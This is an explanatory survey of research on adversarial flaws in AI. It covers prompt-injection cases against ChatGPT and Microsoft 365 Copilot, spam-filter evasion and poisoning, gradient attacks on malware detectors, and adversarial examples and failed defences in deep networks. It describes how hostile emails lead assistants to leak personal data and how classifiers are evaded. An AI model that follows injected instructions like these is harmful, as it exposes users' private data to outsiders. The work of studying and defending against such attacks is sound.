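# How Security and Machine Learning Researchers Have Understood Adversarial Flaws in AI

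## Three ways to understand an adversarial flaw

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from patterns in data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An adversarial flaw is a weakness that lets someone deliberately make such a system fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The input may be a spam email reworded to slip past a filter, a road sign with stickers that a car's camera misreads, or a web page whose text hijacks an AI assistant. Researchers in computer security and machine learning have studied these failures since 2004, and they still disagree about what kind of problem they are. The disagreement matters because the kind of problem determines who has to act and when they can stop.

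An attack on OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, illustrates the disagreement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that outside security researchers reported to the company. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a short list of tasks. Further down, it claims that the reader's "assistant tool" has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, and tells the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system at a public web address. In testing, when a user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails for anything about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions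 to follow and text to read.

### One email, three diagnoses

Under the bug framing, the email has exposed a defect in a product, and the maker should find and fix it. Computer security has settled terms for this. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, stated or implied. The implied policy here is that a stranger should not be able to extract an employee's address by email. A fix, such as a patch, removes the vulnerability, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes harm less likely or less severe.

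Treating an adversarial flaw as a bug that the maker is responsible for fixing has worked in practice. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office, leak private data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June under CVE-2025-32711, a public identifier that organisations use to track the vulnerability. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks outside the research.

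The same flaw coming back by another route would count against this view, and there is some evidence of that. In 2026 Microsoft published a record of another Copilot flaw that let an outsider obtain information over a network, and described it as "fully mitigated". After an earlier email-borne leak, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses before opening them. A researcher then found a way to bypass the protection completely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Any large program has more than one bug, so recurrence counts against the bug framing only if the repairs leave a common cause untouched. Here they plausibly do, since the Copilot repair of May 2025 fixed one route out of the system but at most mitigated the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

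The statistical framing treats that readiness as an error left over from training. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes a rule for each case, so the model gets some cases wrong, and the 50% in the email test is an error rate like any other. Solving the problem means reducing that rate to a level the application can tolerate, which is mainly the job of the people who train the model. OpenAI reports some progress, saying that safety training leads the agent to refuse in most of the attacks it knows of, but the company does not expect the rate to reach zero. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

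Two findings would count against the statistical framing. One is a method that removes the error completely. Parameterised queries did this for SQL injection, a similar confusion in which a database ran text typed into a web form as a command. They ended the problem where developers used them, because the database never interprets the text as an instruction. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. The other finding is a low error rate that gives little protection against a persistent attacker, whose success then depends on patience as much as on the model. Suppose that training cut the success of the email attack from 50% to 1% of attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who sends 300 emails still has about a 95% chance that at least one works, and an attacker who studies the failures will do better than that.

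The design framing places the fault in the system around the model rather than in the model itself. A program that can read strangers' mail, open personnel records and send data outside is dangerous if it is ever fooled, and one should assume that it will be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in two real email attacks, receiving mail, retrieving permitted documents, browsing a public page and returning an answer each look legitimate, and the harm comes from combining them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who signs as David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. David C recommends using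 ordinary software around the model to limit what it can do. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email would have no access to personnel records.

On this view, the problem is solved when a fooled model can do no intolerable harm. Responsibility lies with whoever assembles the system and whoever decides to use it, and David C accepts that some jobs may therefore be a poor use for a language model. Evidence against the design framing would be harm that occurs despite the limits, or limits so tight that the product is no longer useful. The Copilot case provides some evidence of both. Copilot already had a rule that its interface could load content only from approved addresses, but the attack sent the data out through an approved Microsoft service. A defender of the design framing can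 fairly reply that Microsoft drew the rule badly, but this means that the safeguards need bug-fixing too. On usefulness, Reddy and Gujral concede that keeping outside emails away from Copilot restores a boundary but excludes some relevant information.

One organisation can hold all three views at once. OpenAI repaired particular leaks, trained its models to refuse, and built a check that either blocks a suspicious transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for consent. Researchers disagree about which of these defences to rely on when the others fail.

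### Worst cases and averages

The two fields disagree partly because they measure success differently. Security researchers assume that an opponent will adapt to a defence. Following a principle of the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, they also assume that the opponent knows everything about how the defence works except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. They then consider the worst that this opponent could do. They rarely expect a perfect defence. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual aim as making an attack cost more than it is worth.

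Machine learning researchers usually train a model on part of their data and report its test error, the share of the remaining examples it gets wrong. Test error predicts performance well as long as future inputs resemble the test set. Shared test sets let researchers compare thousands of models on equal terms, and much of the field's progress depends on them. But because test error is an average, it can hide a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it within hours.

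The two traditions also differ in what they will tolerate. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote to a security workshop, compared the attack success rates that different fields regard as state of the art. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, restated the comparison with a breaking point for each field:

| Field | Attacker's chance against a good defence | Chance at which the defence counts as broken |
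|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² (about one in four billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (one in two) | 2⁰ (certainty) |

These slides are meant to provoke, and nobody measured the three rows in the same way. Still, the gap is real. The email worked half the time, which exactly matches the machine learning row.

Machine learning researchers have their own way of bringing the attacker into the measurement. They speak of robustness, by which they mean how well a model holds up when someone alters its inputs within stated limits. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition, which in words and symbols runs:

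robustness = the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(f(x′), y) for any x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here x is an input, y is the right answer and f is the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, so a lower value means a more robust model. D measures the distance between the original input and the altered one, x′. The perturbation limit ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make. For a picture, it might limit how much any single pixel can change. Researchers often report a simpler figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

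The formula is only partly a worst case, because it takes the worst alteration of each example but then averages over the examples. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 600 correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 60%. An attacker given a random picture fails 60% of the time, but an attacker who can choose has 400 pictures that will work, and 100 of those need no alteration. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call using these unaltered pictures the "test set attack". They point out that many defences raise ordinary test error, which makes this simplest of attacks easier.

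Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. An error that affects a tiny share of possible inputs is still dangerous if attackers can easily find it with a standard method. In his view, designers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present, rather than assume they never will be, which is too optimistic, or always will be, which is too pessimistic.

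### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security and machine learning researchers both say that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, but they often mean different things by the term.

In systems security, engineers build a threat model by looking at a real product and asking who might want to abuse it, how, and at what cost. Evans (2019), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gave students a short list of questions: what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and how much they can spend. For the Copilot leak, Reddy and Gujral describe an outsider who wants a company's internal files and can email its staff but cannot query the assistant directly. The victim only needs to ask Copilot for a summary now and then. A threat model like this can be wrong, because the engineers may overlook an attacker or a cheaper method.

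In much of the literature on adversarial examples, "threat model" means the mathematical condition in the formula above, that the attacker receives an input and may change it by less than ε. Carlini and colleagues defend this precision because, without a stated limit, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivial to refute. They admit that limits on the size of the change match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

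Gilmer and colleagues doubted that solving the mathematical problem would make anyone safer. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. To defeat a car's recognition of stop signs, an attacker can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The email case doesn't fit the mathematical version either, because the attacker writes the whole message from scratch and there is no original input from which to measure a distance. A precise limit still lets researchers test whether a defence works as its makers claim, but researchers can only judge whether the defence was worth building by surveying attackers.

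### Framings do not follow affiliation

The division between the design and statistical framings does not match the division between security and machine learning researchers. Gilmer and colleagues, who accused the literature on defences of studying "toy games", worked at Princeton University and at Google Brain, then one of the leading machine learning laboratories. Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, examined deployed systems with millions of users. They traced many vulnerabilities to the program code that combined the outputs of several models, where a more accurate model would not have helped.

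Security specialists do not always promise a patch either. The NCSC's David C warns that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Ariel Fogel, a researcher at OWASP (a non-profit group known for its lists of the main risks to web applications), told a security conference in June 2026 that it remains an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Impossibility arguments can also lead to security engineering. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no improvement in language models will let them reliably block forbidden content by its meaning, partly because a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces. It concludes that developers should treat the task as a security problem and adapt that field's older methods of control.

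Industry practitioners may not hold any of the three views in a pure form. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Most academic work isolates a single model, but the practitioners tended to describe whole workflows with several components, which is close to the design framing. They also conflated different dangers, so someone might begin a sentence about fooling a model and end it talking about cryptographic keys. The sample was small, and it included only companies with fewer than 200 employees because the two multinationals the researchers approached declined to take part.

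## Spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

Researchers first studied adversarial flaws in products that people were already attacking. In the early 2000s, spam filters typically used naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. These filters worked well until spammers began adding words common in legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When developers learned to detect those tricks, spammers switched to new ones.

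A simplified filter shows why the tricks work. It gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. It then adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total is above 2. Suppose a spammer's advertisement scores 4.5, and the spammer knows some innocent words, such as "seminar" and "minutes", that each subtract 0.5. Adding five of these words lowers the score to 2, so the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

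The obvious response is to collect the spam that got through, label it and retrain the filter. The six words now appear in spam about as often as in legitimate mail, so their weights move close to zero and the advertisement scores 4.5 again. The spammer then picks six other words, and the filter has to be retrained again. Retraining can also hurt honest senders. For example, a genuine email about an invoice might contain four of the original six words, which lowered its score from 3 to 1 before retraining. After retraining, it scores 3 and goes to the spam folder.

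### The spammer's costs and the filter's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change, because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. If the spammer would lose more from the disguise than they would gain from delivery, they leave the message alone. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a genuine email. Dalvi and colleagues set the loss from delivered spam at 1 and tried 10, 100 and 1,000 for the loss from a blocked genuine email.

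In their model the spammer works out the cheapest set of changes that will get a message past the filter. The filter then takes this into account. For each message x′ that arrives, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives, given spam) = the sum of P(x, given spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

In the simplified example, a message that scores 1.5 and contains six innocent words becomes suspicious, because a 4.5-point advertisement disguised with those words would look the same.

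Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking genuine mail set at 10, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the original spam messages. It missed all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed to anticipate these changes missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164, compared with 408 for naive Bayes.

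These results rest on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's exact weights, and the spammer does not realise that the filter has adapted. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing, and in the version where the spammer adds words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer had used stopped looking innocent to the filter, so the spammer dropped them, and the next retraining made them look innocent again.

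### Learning about a filter from outside

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which arrived. The spammer starts with an advertisement that the filter blocks and another message that it lets through. Their algorithm makes the second message more like the advertisement step by step, keeping a step only if the filter still lets the result through. It first removes single differences between the two messages where it can, then looks for pairs of differences that it can replace with one new difference. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step is left, the message has at most twice as many differences from the advertisement as the best possible disguise. The proof applies to filters that add up weights, as in the example above, when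 every difference counts equally.

They then trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had sorted by hand. Against naive Bayes, a spammer choosing from 1,000 common English words typically needed 34 changes to disguise a message, and about 25,000 test messages to find those changes. With a list of 23,000 words, the spammer typically needed only 23 changes but about 261,000 test messages. The attack could not get started in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter, because swapping words in the body of the email never revealed one that affected the filter's decision.

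Lowd and Meek chose an algorithm that was easy to analyse rather than one that used few messages, so the 25,000 messages it sent to disguise one advertisement may overstate what a spammer would need. Huang, Joseph and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that a real spammer doesn't need the best disguise and can stop at the first one that is good enough. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learned this way would still be useful after the filter was next retrained.

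### Attacks on the training data

Retraining can also give the attacker a way in, because it lets outsiders influence what the filter learns. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, separated this danger from the spammer's word tricks in a classification of attacks that later researchers adopted. It has three axes:

| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Influence: does the attacker affect training? | **Causative**: the attacker alters the training data. **Exploratory**: the attacker leaves training alone and probes or studies the system. |
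| Specificity: how particular is the goal? | **Targeted**: the attacker cares about one input or a few. **Indiscriminate**: any failure of a broad kind will do. |
| Security violation: what goes wrong? | **Integrity**: something harmful gets through. **Availability**: the system makes so many errors that people can't use it. |

Huang and colleagues later added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to extract confidential information. Adding innocent words to spam is an exploratory attack on integrity. Researchers also call this an evasion attack, in which the attacker fools a trained model with a crafted input. Causative attacks are now better known as poisoning.

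Huang and colleagues described a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter. The attacker sends emails that contain a large part of the dictionary. When the user marks them as spam, the filter retrains and learns to treat thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam. Genuine mail then goes to the spam folder until the user turns the filter off, which lets all the spam through. In a targeted version, a dishonest business fills its emails with words that a competitor's customers are likely to use, so the competitor never sees their orders.

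Defences against poisoning had drawbacks. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that treats anything within a fixed distance of the average of its past data as normal. An attacker can feed it points just inside that distance, and each retraining then moves the average a little towards whatever the attacker wants the detector to accept. If the detector starts with N genuine points and never discards any data, moving its centre by D times the fixed distance takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 genuine points, that means about 1,700 attack points to move it by one such distance and about 19,000 to move it by three. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, but Huang and colleagues noted that a detector that keeps all its old data also becomes slower and slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

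One defense tried for SpamBayes tested each new training message and discarded any that made the filter noticeably less accurate. It removed every dictionary email. But when there was no attack, it lowered the share of genuine mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95%, while raising the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%.

### Why researchers expected the contest to continue

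*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, describes how image spam developed. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where filters that read words could not detect it. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam images and using software to extract the text. Spammers then added random visual noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Filter makers in turn trained new classifiers on how the images looked. Image spam eventually declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

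Biggio and Roli called this pattern reactive, because each side responds only after the other has acted. In a proactive approach, the designer works out before release who might attack and how, simulates those attacks, adds defences where the damage looks serious, and repeats the process. This can protect users from attacks the designer anticipates, but it offers little against unforeseen ones. Biggio and Roli recommended proactive design, along with reactive measures such as frequent retraining and decoy accounts that collect new spam. They thought some applications might even do better with reactive defence than with attempts to predict every attack.

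None of this early work promised a permanent fix. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to make each round of the arms race faster and cheaper for the defender, but wrote that "complete automation will never be possible". Barreno and colleagues listed avoiding arms races as an open problem. Five years later, Huang and colleagues reported that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. Lowd and Meek were the most hopeful, since they thought their line of work might lead to classifiers provably hard to reverse-engineer.

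Huang and colleagues traced the difficulty to an assumption behind most learning methods, that future data will resemble the training data. An attacker has every reason to violate it. This explanation is close to the statistical framing because it places the cause in learning itself. In practice, though, the people who ran filters followed the bug framing and patched one trick after another. They could keep doing so because each failure did little harm. Dalvi and colleagues called a single spam email reaching the user "a relatively insignificant event". A malware detector's failures are more serious, since one malicious file may be enough to compromise a computer.

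### Gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers

Around 2010, some researchers hoped that more complex models would resist evasion. In a linear filter like the one in the spam example, each word has a fixed weight, so an attacker who knows the weights knows which words to add. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so the attacker has no simple list of what to change.

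In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, at the University of Tübingen, published results that seemed to support this hope. They had built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The attack succeeded half the time against a linear version of the detector, but their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear version worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files (quoted in Biggio's 2025 keynote, *Wild Patterns*). Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but they suspected that the nonlinear version's mathematics was too hard for an attacker to invert.

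As Biggio and Roli later objected, the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one revealed little about how that classifier would do against an attack designed for it. To design one, they needed to know which changes to an input would lower a nonlinear classifier's score. They could find these using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a function's value increases fastest. A linear filter's gradient is its list of weights and is the same for every input, while a nonlinear classifier's gradient varies from one input to the next. An attacker can still calculate it, change the input slightly to lower the score, and repeat.

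Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built their attack on this idea. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors, so they helped to overturn their own conclusion. If x⁰ is the original malicious file and g is the classifier's score, with higher values meaning more suspicious, the attacker looks for:

the x with the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

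The altered file's distance from the original is d, and d_max is the perturbation limit. When a step goes past the limit, the algorithm moves back to the nearest permitted point. The steps can also lead into regions with little training data, where the classifier's scores are unreliable. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added an optional term that moves the altered file towards known harmless ones. The term makes evasion more likely to succeed but may require more changes to the file.

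They used the method against support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin they can find, and against neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them. The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs. The classifiers examined the keywords that label parts of a PDF's structure. Deleting content could break the malicious file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords.

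The attack evaded both types of classifier, including the nonlinear support vector machines that had looked robust. A later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade the linear support vector machine. It also credits the work as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when the attacker had no access to the target. The attacker trained a substitute (surrogate) classifier of the same type on 100 files from a similar source, ran the attack on it, and sent the resulting files to the real detector. According to Biggio and Roli, these files evaded the real detector with high probability.

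To show the effect visually, Biggio and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Small changes to the pixels of a 3 made the classifier read it as a 7. The experiments used only a thousand PDFs and two digits, but they refuted the idea that nonlinearity is enough to protect a classifier.

### The dispute over origins

Many later papers start the story in 2014, when Szegedy and others reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a deep neural network, one with many layers, misidentify it. They called such altered pictures adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli consider 2014 the wrong start date, and a slide in Biggio's 2025 keynote reads "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" They describe much of the work that followed as an independent rediscovery of known results.

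The history of this research goes back further than 2004. Barreno and colleagues trace the theory to a 1993 paper by Kearns and Li on learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Some of the early work also appeared where machine learning researchers would see it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio and others, appeared in 2012 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and used the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks.

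The two groups started with different questions, and Biggio and Roli do not accuse Szegedy's group of copying. Biggio's group wanted to know how an attacker would get past a detector. Szegedy's group was trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that people could hardly notice the changes they found.

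The spam and malware papers had shown that attackers could defeat classifiers where everyone knew attacks were happening. The later image results added that the networks then transforming computer vision were unstable even in tasks where nobody had thought about attackers, and they brought far more researchers to the subject. Defences also improved later. Dalvi and colleagues had already built a filter that anticipated simulated attacks, but in his keynote, Biggio credits a 2018 paper by Madry and others with the first method of training on attacked inputs that held up against many different attacks.

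The clearest loss concerned how to test a defence. Finding the smallest change that fools a model measures its sensitivity well, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. In the spam example, the smallest disguise is five words, which brings the score to 2. If the filter's owner lowers the threshold to 1.9, the filter catches that message and the defence seems to work. But a spammer who adds 20 words can bring the score down to −5.5, far below the new threshold. Biggio and colleagues had made this point in 2013, which is why their attack minimises the score within a limit on the size of the change. Biggio and Roli report that several later defences for deep networks stopped attacks that made the smallest possible change, but failed against Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which aimed for high confidence in the wrong answer. Another defence, distillation, failed against an attack that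 used a surrogate model, essentially the approach Biggio's group had described in 2013.

Biggio has a stake in this argument, since his group's papers are among those that others overlooked. The parallels he points to are real, but they don't prove that reading the older papers would have prevented the later mistakes. Šrndić and Laskov were security researchers working on malware, nine years after Dalvi and colleagues had written about spammers who adapt to each new filter, and they still tested a nonlinear detector with an attack better suited to a linear one.

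## Adversarial examples in deep networks and the defences that failed, 2013 to 2020

By 2013, deep neural networks had achieved the best results yet in recognising speech and images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what these networks had learned. One of their experiments took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for:

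the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 (black) and 1 (white)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they used a standard optimisation routine that weighs the size of r against the network's loss on the label l. The routine found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, to label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

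### A puzzle about generalisation

These networks generalised well by the usual measure, their error on test pictures that were not in the training data. Yet almost every test picture had a near-identical neighbour that the network got wrong. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set practically never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies close to every picture, just as there is a rational number close to every point on the number line. They said they did not know how often such examples occur.

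Two other results made it hard to dismiss the errors as a quirk. The first showed that the direction of a change to an image mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, a designed change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

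Szegedy and colleagues also found that the errors carried over between networks. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then designed changes to fool one network, scaled them up to 0.1 per pixel, and gave the altered digits to the other. The second network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same strength. If the errors were accidents of a particular training run, two networks with no training examples in common should not have shared so many. The transfer also meant that an attacker could use a substitute model in place of the target, as Biggio's group had found with malicious PDFs.

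Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a small difference between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A limit that high allows adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist, whereas a low enough limit would have ruled them out.

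### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation than scattered pockets of error. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, like the simplified spam filter described earlier. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, its weights have an average size of 0.1, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only about 0.001, but they all push it the same way, so together they shift it by:

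1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the classifier decides by whether the score is above or below zero, a designed change that shifts the score by 1.0 reverses any decision made by a smaller margin. Random changes of the same size to the inputs mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than in a small colour photograph, and weights of the same size, the designed change shifts the score by 100 and the random one by about 0.3.

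Deep networks are not linear. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If that is why they are vulnerable, an attack designed for linear models should work on them too. The "fast gradient sign method" tests this prediction with a single calculation:

altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

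The attack moves every pixel by the full perturbation limit ε, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. It takes one large step instead of the many small gradient steps that Biggio's group had used. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It also raised the error rate of a linear classifier for distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

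The linear explanation also accounts for errors that carry over from one model to another. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave digits designed to fool a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement with a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives confident answers only near particular points, was only 54.3%. The radial basis function network also made many mistakes under attack, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%, so a user could have discarded those answers. However, it generalised poorly, and the group found deeper versions hard to train. They suggested that by favouring models that are easy to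 train, the field had ended up with ones that are easy to mislead.

Later evidence supports only a loose version of the linear explanation. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The strict version assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict assumption, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that networks are roughly linear over short distances, because a path can cross many boundaries without the slope changing much.

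### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers. Szegedy and colleagues had tried it too, but their attack was too slow for extensive use. Adversarial training with the one-step attack cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it between 86% and 90%. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the result gave little evidence of how the network would do against a stronger one.

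Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by defining what a robust network should achieve:

min over θ of: the average, over examples (x, y) from D, of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part, which describes the attacker, is the worst-case loss from the robustness formula given earlier. Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss. D is now the source of the data, and δ (delta) is the attacker's change, chosen from the set S of permitted changes. In these experiments, S contains every change that alters each pixel by at most ε.

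The outer part, the "min", describes the defender. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the numbers that training adjusts, and the defender looks for the θ that makes the average worst-case loss over the data as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered pictures, so the only new element is the attacker's move. This is the same average that the earlier formula used to measure a finished network, now used as the goal of training.

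Mądry and colleagues approximated the attacker's best move with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in many small steps. Like the attack by Biggio's group, it moves back to the limit whenever a step goes past it, but it starts from a random point within the limit. The network then learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. With seven attack steps for each update to the network, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

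Their MNIST network, trained with a limit of 0.3, classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the much weaker one-step attack. The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under attack. The same network had reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures with ordinary training, so the defence more than doubled the mistakes on those pictures and still failed on over half the attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

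Their optimism rested on two findings. Larger networks did better, while small ones trained against the strong attack learned only to assign every picture to the same class. The attack also seemed to come close to the true worst case. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a picture, it found many different changes with almost the same loss, and none with a much higher loss. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They had evidence for this but no proof, so they published their models and invited others to break them.

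The same experiments show where the linear explanation fails. If the loss were linear within the limit, the one-step attack would find the worst change, and training against it would be enough. Mądry and colleagues found that this training could be adequate for small limits. For larger ones, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of changes the one-step attack produces but remained defenceless against PGD.

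### Thirty defences overturned

Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than expected even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against an attacker who knew, five added no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

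A high detection rate proved misleading for one of these methods, which trained the network to assign altered digits to an eleventh class, "adversarial". In Carlini and Wagner's test, it caught 98.5% of the altered digits from an attacker unaware of the extra class. They then ran their attack on the retrained network, treating the eleventh class as one more answer to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than before.

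The best of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flagged any picture whose label varied between runs. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. On that result alone, the defence would have seemed partly successful. They then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of the altered pictures evaded detection. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but they were still invisible.

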